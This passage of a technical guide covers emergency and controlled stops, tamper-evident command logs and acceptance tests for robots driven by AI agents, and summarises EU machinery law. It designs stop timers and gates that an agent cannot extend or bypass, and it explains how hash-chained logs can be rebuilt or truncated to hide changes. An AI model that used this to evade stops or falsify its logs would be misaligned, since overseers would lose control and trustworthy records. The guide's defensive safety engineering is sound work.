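| Reactor that needs cooling | It overheats within minutes | Feed shut, contents cool | Minutes to hours | Cooling pump, stirrer and temperature sensors |

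*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) gives the average humanoid's height as 163 centimetres and its weight as 66 kilograms, and warns that one that fails may trap whatever is underneath it. As a rough estimate, a robot of that height that toppled like a rigid rod from a lean of 5 degrees would reach the floor in 1.2 seconds, and its head would land at about 6.9 metres per second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A real robot with limp joints would crumple and probably land closer to its feet. Even so, anyone within about 1.6 metres is in danger, including a worker who has just pressed a button on the robot's body.

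A 2-kilogram drone that loses power at 50 metres hits the ground at about 31 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying forward at 10 metres per second, it lands 32 metres further on, perhaps outside the cleared area. A powered descent at 2 metres per second takes 25 seconds but reduces the impact energy from about 980 joules to 4. Hovering only delays the descent, because the battery runs down. If the flight controller itself has failed, the drone can't land under control, and the best remaining protection is a parachute with its own battery and trigger.

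A robot arm's motors should hold the load until the brakes have closed. If the motors are already off and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to close, a load in free fall drops about 5 centimetres in that time. The gripper also needs a way to hold the load when power is cut. A suction cup lets go soon after its pump stops, whereas a gripper that a spring holds closed keeps its grip without power.

If the arm has pinned a packer's hand to the table, holding on is the wrong response, but the stop circuit can't detect whether the arm is pressing on a hand or a box. The builder can limit the pressing force so that a trapped hand isn't injured, and add a brake release that works without power. Whoever uses the release has to support the arm, or it will drop. An arm carrying a patient, for example from bed to wheelchair, needs enough stored energy to set the patient down if the power is cut.

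The chemical process has the slowest emergency of the four. Suppose a reaction releases 100 kilowatts in a tonne of liquid that takes 2,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree. Without cooling, the liquid warms by 3 degrees a minute at first. If the reaction gets out of control at 30 degrees above normal, there are just over four minutes to act, rather than the ten that steady heating would allow, because reactions run roughly twice as fast for every 10 degrees. An emergency stop should therefore shut off the feed and leave the cooling on. If power fails, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the cooling valve. The cooling pump needs backup power.

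### How Agility redesigned the stop on its walking robot

Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid robot that moves bins and parts in warehouses and factories. *Built for the Real World*, the company's account of the robot's stops, describes a design that went wrong. By the third generation, Digit's only functional safety measure was a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller, but placed it outside the robot. When communication with the robot failed, Digit fell, a risk the company had not accounted for.

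The probable cause is the rule that a machine must stop when it loses its signal, which is sound for most machines. An external controller can't supervise a gentle stop over a broken link, so the robot can only do what its hardware does by default. If the default is to cut power, the robot will fall whenever the radio link fails.

Agility's next design put a safety controller on board that can step in when the main control system has a software fault or makes a bad decision. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the company also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. The robot now makes this stop when communication fails, too. The customer's staff can intervene with a handheld control unit.

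These changes made the stop safer but didn't make the robot safe to stand beside, and Agility kept every deployed Digit behind barriers. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) reports a talk by Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, who said no humanoid yet had "cooperative" safety, the ability to share a space with people without handling the same objects. She also said humanoids lacked even a basic red stop button. She presumably meant the industry in general, since Agility had already announced a safety-rated data link for Digit's emergency stop signals. In her view, the safety methods used for wheeled warehouse robots are hard to apply to humanoids. Wheeled robots keep their distance and stop when someone comes near, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful and keep its balance while it stops.

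In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot built to work near people without barriers. It watches for people and can avoid them, stop or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If the robot lowers its body before anyone is close, it has much less far to fall if it later loses power. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes a related idea, in which the robot powers off parts of itself when it recognises a person. For example, the arms could lose power while the legs keep balancing.

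The robot has to start sitting down early. Suppose it needs 0.2 seconds to detect a person and 2 seconds to sit, while the person walks towards it at 1.5 metres per second. The person covers 3.3 metres in that time and should still be 1.6 metres away when the robot finishes, in case it topples on the way down. The person therefore has to come into view at least 4.9 metres away. Someone who appears at a blind corner 3 metres away will be within 1.6 metres in less than a second, before the robot can finish sitting, so it should already be moving slowly or keep further from the corner.

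The public evidence for Digit 5 is mostly the company's statements and video, which give no rate of missed detections or failed descents. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar wheeled machines. Digit 5 can lift about 50 pounds (23 kilograms), and holding a load that heavy in front of its body changes the balance it needs for the descent. A builder should ask for tests of the descent with the heaviest load, mid-step and on the floor where the robot will work.

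### The draft standard for robots that balance

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that move around and balance actively. When experts proposed a new standard, BSI listed the gaps in the existing ones: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the ISO 10218 standards don't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites.

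The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to close these gaps. It defines a robot with actively controlled stability as one that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft covers robots with legs, balancing wheels or other means of moving on the ground, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover drones, robots that a person steers throughout, robots in homes, or dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A committee will write a separate second part on installing the robots in a particular application.

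The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by the Serbian standards institute (ISS). By mid-2026 ISO had begun asking national bodies to comment on a committee draft, ahead of a wider vote. The German institute DIN opened a project in March 2026 to adopt the result as a German and European standard. The requirements can still change, so for now a claim that a robot "meets ISO 25785-1" can mean only that it meets some version of the draft.

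Employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics help lead the US delegation, along with a representative of an industry association. They know how these robots fail, but their employers have an interest in requirements that their own designs can meet. Independent test methods would reduce that concern. Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards* proposes that bodies such as ASTM, IEEE and NIST define how to measure stability, while ISO and its national counterparts set out how a robot must behave when it starts to become unstable.

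### A controlled stop with a timer behind it

A robot that needs power to stay upright will fall if its power is cut immediately, but it may never stop if it relies only on a controlled stop and the software fails. The remedy is the independent timer described earlier for category 1 stops, which starts at the stop request and cuts power when it expires.

The length of the timer, T, has to satisfy two conditions:

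t_c < T < t_h

Here t_c is the longest time a working controlled stop can take, and t_h is the longest time a machine can safely go without responding to the stop command. Suppose a humanoid walks at 1 metre per second, needs up to 2 seconds to sit down, and is 5 metres from the nearest place where people may stand. If it keeps walking, it must lose power before it comes within 1.6 metres of that place, so t_h is 3.4 seconds. A 2.5-second timer meets both conditions. If people may stand only 3 metres away, t_h falls to 1.4 seconds, which is shorter than the 2-second stop, so no timer works. The builder then has to slow the robot. At 0.4 metres per second, t_h rises to 3.5 seconds and the 2.5-second timer is acceptable again.

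To stay out of the agent's control, the timer has to start at the first stop request and ignore later ones. If each request restarted it, an agent that sent one every second could keep the motors powered forever, either deliberately or through a programming error. The circuit should also disconnect the agent's motion commands as soon as the timer starts, so that the agent can't walk the robot away during the remaining seconds. The agent may trigger the controlled stop but shouldn't be able to skip it, because cutting power immediately is dangerous on this machine. Only the safety controller may cut power early, once its sensors confirm that the robot is sitting.

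The same arrangement needs different times and a different last step on other machines. A drone that may fly at 50 metres and descends at 2 metres per second needs a timer of more than 25 seconds, and when the timer expires a parachute should open as the rotors stop. The loaded excavator needs a timer longer than 8 seconds because its planned stops may last that long. In the reactor, the last step could be to open a valve that works without power and releases a cold liquid into the vessel to halt the reaction, but it must not be to cut all power. In every case the hardware can carry out the last step without the software, which may have failed.

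### The price of keeping the power on

Keeping the motors powered is worthwhile only if the controlled stop usually works. If a fall causes 1 unit of harm, and a robot that walks on until the timer expires and then falls causes 5, a controlled stop that fails with probability q has an expected harm of 5q, assuming a successful stop causes none. This is less than the harm from cutting power at once only when q is below one in five.

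In the earlier example, the robot's main computer was already frozen three out of every ten times someone pressed the button. If the controlled stop ran on that computer, q would be at least 0.3 and the expected harm at least 1.5, which is worse than letting the robot fall every time. With a separate controller that fails once in 100 stops, the expected harm is 0.05. The code that performs the controlled stop therefore has to run independently of the agent and the main computer, and it needs a safety rating like the rest of the stop circuit.

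A rating of this kind is much harder to obtain than one for a relay, because the motor drives have to keep working. A dead drive is harmless in a circuit that only removes power, but in a robot that has to sit down under control, a dead drive in one knee can make it fall. Suppose the legs have 12 drives, and each fails once in a million hours. Together they fail 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in nine and a half years of continuous operation. That rate meets only performance level a, even without counting failures in the balance sensors and software. The safety functions of Digit's onboard controller meet level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*, but that rating alone doesn't establish that the whole descent, with its motors, sensors and balancing software, is equally reliable.

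If the robot learned to walk by training, its software adds another difficulty, because ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for AI. Agility is contributing to a separate document on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and argues for measuring how often a model fails and monitoring it after deployment. A more modest solution, available now, is for the builder to write a small fixed program that only lowers the robot, and have the safety controller switch to it, as in the Simplex arrangement described earlier. The program must work from any posture the robot may take, so the builder may have to forbid long strides and high reaches from which the program can't recover.

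Certification takes time and money, and it has become part of a legal dispute in one case. Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at Figure, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). The law firm DDG's summary of the complaint says he had recommended keeping a certified emergency-stop system. Mike Kalil's blog post *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* adds that the complaint accuses Figure of removing an emergency-stop certification. Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false, according to Choi. None of these accounts reports a ruling, and the allegations are not evidence of how Figure's robots stop. A buyer of any humanoid can ask for the certificate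 and check that it names the exact model and covers the controlled stop as well as the button.

Builders can also reduce how much they have to certify. A wheeled base that stays upright without power removes the problem of falling, and many factory floors are flat enough for one. Where legs are necessary, the drives can short-circuit the motor windings when power goes off. The motors then resist turning, so the robot sinks slowly instead of collapsing, though it may still topple sideways. The remaining option is the barrier Agility used for its earlier robots. It takes up floor space and limits the work the robot can share with people, but if it stands further away than the robot can walk and fall before the timer expires, a failed controlled stop damages the robot but injures nobody.

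## Recording commands so that an incident can be reconstructed

Ordinary robot logs may not show why a machine needed an emergency stop. According to the RCAN Working Group's *AI Decision Accountability at the Protocol Layer* (2026), the logging requirements in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 cover who accessed the control system, but not which AI model produced a command or whether a person had to approve it. The group is promoting its own protocol as a solution, but an investigator would need both facts whichever protocol a robot uses.

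### What to record for each command

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) lists eight things to record about each action of a software agent: the proposed action, the results of the checks, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed, the information the agent used, the software versions and who delegated the task. For a physical machine, the record also needs to include sensor readings, measured motion and any stop.

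| Content | Example for the strap cut | When to write it |
|---|---|---|
| Command and details | Cut strap, box 14, packing table, at most 0.1 m/s | Before the motion |
| Agent and versions | Agent's name, model version, hash of its settings | Before |
| Authority | Tier 2, class 2, the permission used | Before |
| Check results | Each rule and simulation, its version, pass or refusal | Before |
| Approval | Who approved, when, and the screen she saw | Before |
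| Sensor state | Scanner data, camera picture, joint positions and their age | Before |
| Dispatch | Time and hash of the exact trajectory | Just before release |
| Measured motion | Commanded and actual joint positions, motor current | During |
| Stop | What triggered it, when torque went off, when the arm stood still | During |
| Outcome | A picture of the cut strap, or an error | After |

RCAN requires much less. An entry must record only the sender's identity, the robot's address, the time, a message number and the outcome, so an entry for the cut need not identify the strap. RCAN's *AI Accountability* adds the model's name, version and stated confidence, and a link to a separate record of its reasoning. The working group says recording the model's identity is mandatory, but the specification only recommends it.

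Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of the record because its form varies between providers and it may contain confidential material. RCAN keeps it and lets only the robot's owner read it. The reasoning can give an investigator a lead, but it may contain the model's mistake. The pictures and text the model received are more useful, because an investigator can give them to the same model again and see whether it repeats the mistake.

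Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one particular safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct match. The researchers designed both the failures and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Intention first, outcome afterwards

*PALA-1* (Sparysh and Verteletskyi, 2026), a draft log format for robots and AI systems, uses separate entries for the start and end of an action, because if the software wrote only one entry when the motion ended, a crash during the motion would leave no record of the command that may have caused it. An investigator who finds a start entry without an end entry knows that the arm may have moved and that the result was not recorded.

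RCAN writes its record at dispatch, so "ok" in the outcome field can only mean that the command was sent. A builder who uses RCAN has to add a second entry with the measured motion.

The sources disagree about what to do when the log can't be written. Helixar Labs requires the entry to exist before the actuator receives the command, so a full disk stops the work. Sparysh and Verteletskyi never let logging delay the machine. When records arrive too fast, their software drops some and adds an entry stating how many were dropped and over what period.

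Both rules apply in the workshop. The gate should block a lift or a cut until the first log entry is on storage that survives a power failure. A stop, or a move away from a person, should never wait for the log. The motion controller shouldn't wait either, so losing some joint readings is acceptable if the log marks the gap. If storage fails during a lift, the robot should set the box down first, as it does after a demotion.

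Recording adds little delay if slow steps, such as preparing a signed summary, run in the background. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of 48 microseconds per event, but about one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software was preparing one of these summaries.

### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. In RCAN's sample record, "chain_prev" holds the code of the previous entry and "chain_hash" the entry's own code. RCAN also logs each step of an approval under the number of the original command. The strap cut might produce these three entries, with invented codes shortened to four characters.

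| Entry | Content | chain_prev | chain_hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message 702, cut strap, waiting for approval | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | Message 702, supervisor approves | 7a3f | 19c4 |
| 3 | Message 702, command sent | 19c4 | e05b |

1. The software combines the content of entry 1 with a fixed starting value, 0000, and computes the code 7a3f.
2. It copies 7a3f into entry 2, combines it with the content of that entry and computes 19c4.
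3. It copies 19c4 into entry 3 and computes e05b in the same way.

If someone later changes "approves" to "refuses" in entry 2, anyone who recomputes the entry's code gets, say, b812 instead of 19c4. If the forger also replaces the code in entry 2, the new code no longer matches the copy in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every code from entry 2 to the end of the log.

RCAN uses a secret key for these codes, so an intruder who can edit the log but doesn't have the key can't do this. Signing every entry separately would let each one serve as evidence on its own, but Sparysh and Verteletskyi report that signing took 45 to 61 times as long as hashing.

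### What the chain can't prove

Whoever controls both the log and the key can change entry 2 and rebuild everything after it, so RCAN's claim that its chain exposes a change by any party, including the operator, is too strong. At 48 microseconds per entry, rebuilding a million entries takes less than a minute. RCAN's signatures on individual messages don't prevent this, because the robot holds the signing key too.

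Removing the end of the log is even easier. Without entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, but the evidence that the gate sent the command is gone. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, notes that any beginning of a valid chain is itself valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues found the same weakness when they edited or deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. Checking the chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, which may be the most important one after an accident.

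The remedy is to keep checkpoints elsewhere. The workshop could send the latest code and the number of entries to its insurer every minute. Any later change to an entry made before the last checkpoint would conflict with the insurer's copy. Entries from the most recent minute could still be changed without detection, so every stop should trigger an extra checkpoint at once. The keeper has to be independent because *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run by the operator still requires people to trust the operator.

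Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their checkpoints on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. They consider storage that can't be overwritten sufficient for internal audits. The blockchain is useful when companies in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party to keep the records. A checkpoint is only a code, so it can't restore a log destroyed in a fire along with the robot. The workshop also needs full copies of the log in another place.

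The log can be wrong even with checkpoints. If the scanner failed to detect a packer in a reflective coat, the log will record that nobody was within reach. Commands that bypass the gate, such as those sent from a technician's laptop, won't appear in its log. A separate record of motor activity would at least show that the arm moved without a matching command in the log.

### The wrong strap

Suppose the robot is supposed to cut the strap on box 14, 40 centimetres from the left end of the packing table. Instead, it cuts the strap around a bundle of steel pipes that someone has leaned against the table, at 62 centimetres. The investigator compares the position of the cut at four stages.

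| Cause | Agent proposed | Supervisor approved | Gate sent | Joint sensors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plan | 62 cm | 62 cm | 62 cm | 62 cm |
| Stale approval | 62 cm | 62 cm | 62 cm | 62 cm |
| Failed check | 40 cm | 40 cm | 62 cm | 62 cm |
| Drive fault | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 62 cm |
| Position sensor fault | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm | 40 cm |

A bad plan and a stale approval leave the same numbers in the log, so the investigator also needs the picture the supervisor saw when she approved the command. If it shows the pipes at 62 centimetres, the agent chose the wrong strap and she approved the mistake. The picture also shows whether she could have recognised the pipes. If it shows the box at 62 centimetres, the plan was right at the time and somebody moved the box afterwards. The investigator then looks for the result of the gate's last-moment scene check, which may be missing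 or wrong.

In the third case, the gate released a trajectory that nobody had approved. The gate's check results show whether it skipped the comparison or did it incorrectly. In the fourth, the arm departed from a correct trajectory, and the motor current and brake signals help locate the fault. In the last case, every entry looks normal, and only a camera or a second joint sensor can reveal the error.

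People can supply facts that no sensor recorded, such as why somebody moved a box. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock accident staged with volunteers. The investigators interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and considered their accounts alongside the robot's data.

Unsynchronised clocks can lead investigators to the wrong cause. Suppose the supervisor approves a cut at 14:05:20 and a packer swaps the box and the pipes at 14:05:23, so the approval is stale when the gate sends the command at 14:05:25. If the camera's clock is 4 seconds slow, its recording dates the swap to 14:05:19, before the approval. Unless someone saved the approval picture, it looks as if the supervisor approved the cut with the pipes in plain view.

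RCAN tolerates a clock error of 5 seconds in either direction, so two compliant clocks can differ by up to 10 seconds. The rule is meant to help robots reject old commands that an attacker resends, and it is far too loose for reconstructing an accident. Clocks on one local network can usually be synchronized to within a few milliseconds.

Builders can also make the order of events less dependent on clocks. Each approval can contain the hash of the picture it refers to, and the entries in each log can be numbered consecutively. Sparysh and Verteletskyi add a counter that runs from the moment the device starts, and a field that records whether its clock was synchronised. Investigators can align several recordings by using an event that appears in all of them, such as the arm's first movement.

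### A recorder outside the agent's computer

A log on the agent's computer is least reliable when somebody presses the emergency stop. The computer may have frozen, lost power because of the stop, or been taken over by an intruder. RCAN logs every stop with its time and source, such as a sensor, an operator or the AI model, but the robot's own software writes the entry.

Aviation solved a similar problem with flight data recorders, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including the pilots' control movements and the autopilot's settings (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, 2022). Such recorders sit in rugged units and overwrite their oldest data. A flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds (*Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). Thirty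 seconds would be too short for the strap cut, because the approval alone can take two minutes.

Winfield and colleagues propose a similar recorder for social robots. It stores the position the software commanded for each actuator next to the actual position, and comparing the two identifies the drive fault described above. It also stores the time from both the robot's clock and its own. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't disturb the robot. The draft has two limits for industrial use. It permits a software version on the robot's own controller, which would fail along with that controller, and its checksum detects accidental damage but not deliberate forgery.

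Some industrial safety controllers, such as Yokogawa's ProSafe-RS, already have their own recorder for the sequence of events. The workshop robot could have a similar small recorder with a battery, connected to one-way status signals from the stop circuit. It would log when the button opened each channel, when torque went off and when the joints stood still. These times would also show whether the arm still stops within the expected 0.27 metres. After any stop, the recorder should lock the data from the preceding hours so that new data can't overwrite it.

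### Workers' privacy and storage periods

A camera above the packing table also films the packers, and the log records how quickly the supervisor answers confirmation requests and how often she refuses them. If managers used the log to rate her, she would have a reason to approve faster. The organisation should use these records only for safety investigations, point the camera at the table instead of at faces, and tell workers what it keeps.

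An organisation can erase a film without changing existing entries in the chain if it encrypts the film, stores it outside the chain and puts only its hash in the entry. To erase the film, it destroys the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for software agents, instead clears the encrypted content and records the deletion as a new entry. The chain still passes verification with either method. The hash should cover the encrypted version. If it covered the original, anyone could identify a short item such as an employee's name by hashing every employee's name and looking for a match.

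Encryption also limits what an investigator sees. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three. But their software derives these keys from a shared key, so truly erasing data requires destroying or replacing the shared key. Times and other unencrypted details can still reveal a worker's routine.

Storage periods can differ by type of data. Published figures are only a rough guide. RCAN's sample configuration keeps its log for 90 days, and the RCAN Working Group recommends keeping records of a model's reasoning for at least six months. If the workshop robot carries out 400 commands in a shift, and each command produces five log entries of 512 bytes, its command log grows by about 1 megabyte. Recording the commanded and actual positions of six joints 1,000 times a second, at 4 bytes per position, adds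 about 1.4 gigabytes over the same shift.

The workshop can therefore keep the command log for years at little cost, which helps when an injury claim arrives late or a fault develops slowly. It might keep joint data for a few weeks and film for a few days, subject to any legal minimum. After an accident or a near miss, the workshop has to stop automatic deletion of all records of that event until the investigation and any claims are over.

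## Testing the controls and meeting the legal duties

An acceptance test deliberately provokes failures that could hurt someone, before people start to work beside the machine. For the workshop robot, the tester replaces the blade with a felt pen and uses dummies instead of people. The tester first checks at low speed that the red button works, because someone may need it during the other tests.

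### Seven acceptance tests

The tests start with the gate and end with the brakes, so the robot reaches full speed only after the gate has blocked the commands it should block.

| What the tester does | Pass | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a cut command from a tier 1 agent | The gate refuses and logs the tier as the reason | The arm moves, or the supervisor's screen asks her to approve the cut |
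| Approves a cut, then delays dispatch until the lease expires | The gate refuses and requires a new approval with a new picture | The pen marks the box |
| Moves the box after the approval | The gate refuses, or the monitor stops the motion | The pen marks the spot where the box used to be |
| Mixes unsafe requests with the supervisor's routine ones | She refuses at least the share that the risk calculation assumes | She approves them as quickly as the harmless ones |
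| Disconnects the network during a lift | The robot holds the box or sets it down, and stays still after reconnection | It works through queued commands or resumes by itself |
| Crashes the agent's computer during a drive | The robot stops, and the red button still works | The wheels keep turning at the last commanded speed |
| Presses the button at full speed with the heaviest box | The robot stops within the planned time and distance, holds the box and stays still when the button is released | It stops late, drops the box or restarts |

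The tier test should include permitted commands, because a gate that refuses everything would pass a test of only forbidden commands. Tiers 0 to 3 and classes 0 to 3 give 16 combinations. The gate should refuse the six in which the tier is below the class and send the other ten on to the next check. The tester should also send a forbidden command through a second agent and confirm that a stop request from tier 0 works.

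To test expiry, the tester dispatches one motion just before the lease runs out, which should succeed, and another just after, which should fail. For a 5-second lease, these could be at 4.9 and 5.1 seconds. Using a lease twice should also fail. The tester should then freeze the gate's clock, because the simulated drones described earlier accepted outdated readings when their clocks stopped.

In the changed-scene test, the tester makes one change at a time, so that a refusal has only one possible cause. The tester can move the box in steps of 1 centimetre until the gate detects the shift. If the nearest thing the blade must not touch is 2 centimetres away, a gate that doesn't detect a shift of 3 centimetres fails. Placing a dummy hand on the box and withdrawing the supervisor's permission are separate trials. The tester should make each change once before dispatch and once during the motion.

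One refusal by the supervisor is little evidence of how often she catches unsafe requests. She would have to refuse 29 unsafe test requests in a row to show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 90% of them, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. She should know that these tests take place, but not when. Before they start, the tester has to confirm that the gate blocks a test request even if she approves it.

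Pulling the network cable is the easy test, because the robot loses every message at once. The tester should also delay messages by a few seconds, since a late command may no longer be right for the scene. The tester should both cut the computer's power and freeze it, because losing power stops its signals, but a frozen computer may keep sending the last one.

If a test fails, the builder has to find the cause before repeating it. If a robot fails twice and then passes without any repair, the two failures still count.

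### From stopping time to separation distance

For the stop test, the tester presses the emergency stop button while the robot drives at a set speed, such as 1 metre per second. A separate camera should record the stop, because the robot's own sensors may share the fault the test is meant to find. The tester measures the time from when the button's contacts open until every part of the robot has stopped moving.

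| Condition (30 stops each) | Slowest stop | Longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| No load | 0.53 s | 0.28 m |
| Heaviest box, cold brakes | 0.57 s | 0.30 m |
| Heaviest box, hot brakes | 0.62 s | 0.32 m |

The builder should use the slowest measured stop, not the average, because many stops take longer than the average. A later stop could still be slower. If conditions stay the same, the chance that the next stop takes longer than all n measured ones is 1/(n + 1), which is one in six after 5 stops and one in 31 after 30.

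The stopping time determines how far away a scanner has to detect an approaching person. ISO 13855 is the standard for positioning such safeguards, and Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the current edition, published in 2024:

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

S is the separation distance. K is the speed of approach, usually 1.6 m/s for a walking person and 2 m/s for a reaching hand. T is the total time from detection to standstill. DDS is the distance someone can reach over, through or under the protective field towards the danger before the safeguard responds, according to Controls, Drives & Automation. Z adds allowances for the installation, such as the scanner's measuring error.

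Suppose the workshop robot's scanner and safety controller take 0.1 seconds to respond. The slowest stop takes 0.62 seconds, so T is 0.72 seconds. The scanner detects only legs, so an illustrative DDS of 1.2 metres allows for an outstretched arm. Z is 0.1 metres.

S = 1.6 × 0.72 + 1.2 + 0.1 = 2.45 m

The robot also moves towards the person, by 0.1 metres before the stop begins and 0.32 metres during it. Pilz says the calculation must now include such movement of the danger point, which brings the total to 2.87 metres. According to BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024), the new edition also has a calculation for mobile machines when the direction of a person's approach is unknown.

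The 3-metre boundary in the workshop's class table is therefore just large enough. The earlier minimum of 1.45 metres included a margin of only 20 centimetres instead of an arm's length.

This calculation uses the stopping time from the button test, so it is valid only if the scanner and the button trigger the same kind of braking. If a robot uses different stop categories for the two, the tester has to measure both stopping times.

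### The Lincoln stopping procedure

ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), hosted by the University of Lincoln, gives a practical procedure for testing obstacle-triggered stops on small and medium-sized farm robots. Testers must first confirm that the robot can detect a trolley and a person. The robot then drives itself along a straight path 10 to 20 metres long at 0.5 to 1 metre per second. Each run uses one obstacle, either an adult-height dummy, a trolley or a cardboard box. Some obstacles stand still, while others enter the path 5 seconds before the robot arrives.

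Testers repeat each trial at least five times and measure the reaction time, the braking time and the final gap. To pass, the robot must:

- detect the obstacle in at least 95% of trials
- react within 0.5 seconds of detecting it
- keep at least 30 centimetres away
- stop within 5 centimetres of the calculated point
- never collide

Comparing the robot's actual stopping point with the calculated one is especially useful, because a difference shows that the builder's calculation doesn't match the robot's brakes or the floor. ARRNet also requires testers to record the lighting, the ground, and every missed or false detection, so results can be compared later.

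A workshop should copy the method but not all the limits. A robot that detects obstacles in five out of five trials could still miss up to 45% of them, and showing a 95% detection rate with 95% confidence takes 59 detections in a row. If the workshop robot took the full 0.5 seconds to react instead of 0.1, its separation distance would grow by more than a metre. In the moving-obstacle trials, a robot driving at 1 metre per second gets 5 metres of warning, but a packer may step out from behind boxes 2 metres away. All the trials use firm, dry ground and none involves the emergency stop button, so the workshop needs its own tests for oily floors, heavy loads and the button.

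### What to test again after a change

| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tier, changed scene, planted requests, and the trials of each command | Old permissions should lapse, and the new model may make different mistakes |
| Prompt | Changed scene, planted requests, and a sample of trials of each command | New wording can change the plans |
| Tool or skill | Tier, expiry and changed scene for that skill | The class table may not grade it correctly |
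| Gripper | Changed scene, network, crash and full-speed stop | Weight, reach and grip without power all change |
| Floor | Full-speed stop and obstacle detection | Friction and reflections change |

A new model doesn't require a new stop test if the stop circuit is independent and the speed, load and posture limits stay the same. Separate hardware therefore saves repeated testing, because models change far more often than brakes. A builder who rents a model should keep it on a fixed version, since the provider could otherwise replace it without triggering any tests.

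Floors are easy to overlook because people don't think of them as part of the robot. If a worn or oily floor increases the robot's slowest stopping time from 0.62 to 0.92 seconds and its stopping distance from 0.32 to 0.47 metres, the required separation rises from 2.87 to 3.5 metres. The workshop's 3-metre boundary is then too short, even though the robot hasn't been altered.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

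The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 for new machines on 20 January 2027. The regulation covers most industrial robots and excavators, but excludes aircraft, road vehicles, farm tractors, military machines and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer, so a workshop that assembles its own robot can't leave the manufacturer's duties to its suppliers.

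Both laws require an emergency stop on most machines, with much the same exceptions as ISO 13850, such as portable hand-held tools. The Regulation's rules on operating modes and resets also match that standard. The stop must act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and where necessary it may trigger protective movements, such as a humanoid robot sitting down.

The travelling function of mobile machines has its own rules and is exempt from these stop rules. Where safety requires it, a self-propelled machine needs a second, fully independent device for slowing down and stopping in case the main one fails. An autonomous machine must also work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or both. The workshop robot's arm therefore falls under the emergency stop rule and its wheels under the travel rules, though one circuit can serve both.

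The Regulation requires that faults in the control system's hardware or logic, and the loss of power or network, cause no hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once it has received a stop command. Although the Regulation doesn't expressly require a stop that is independent of an AI agent, a stop that runs on the agent's computer would probably fail these requirements, because one frozen program could both cause the dangerous motion and disable the stop.

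For machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the European Union adds three requirements:

- The control system must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

All machines must also keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. A workshop that deletes joint data after a few weeks must exempt these records.

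The Regulation requires an independent assessment before sale for machine-learning systems that are self-evolving and perform a safety function, but it doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a model that keeps learning in use. It is less clear whether it covers a model that stops learning before delivery. The requirement doesn't apply to an agent that only plans the work while an ordinary scanner and relay protect people.

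Industry associations asked to postpone the independent assessment until at least two years after official guidance is ready, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) also asked to delay the rules on tampering and software logs, because the relevant standards weren't due until late 2026. The lack of standards is a fair complaint, but the Regulation's consolidated text of May 2026 contained neither postponement.

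The Regulation doesn't require a person to approve each command, and a machine in automatic mode may start by itself if this is safe. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position. The function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or by camera. The Regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which counts against any design that relies on someone watching a reliable robot for hours.

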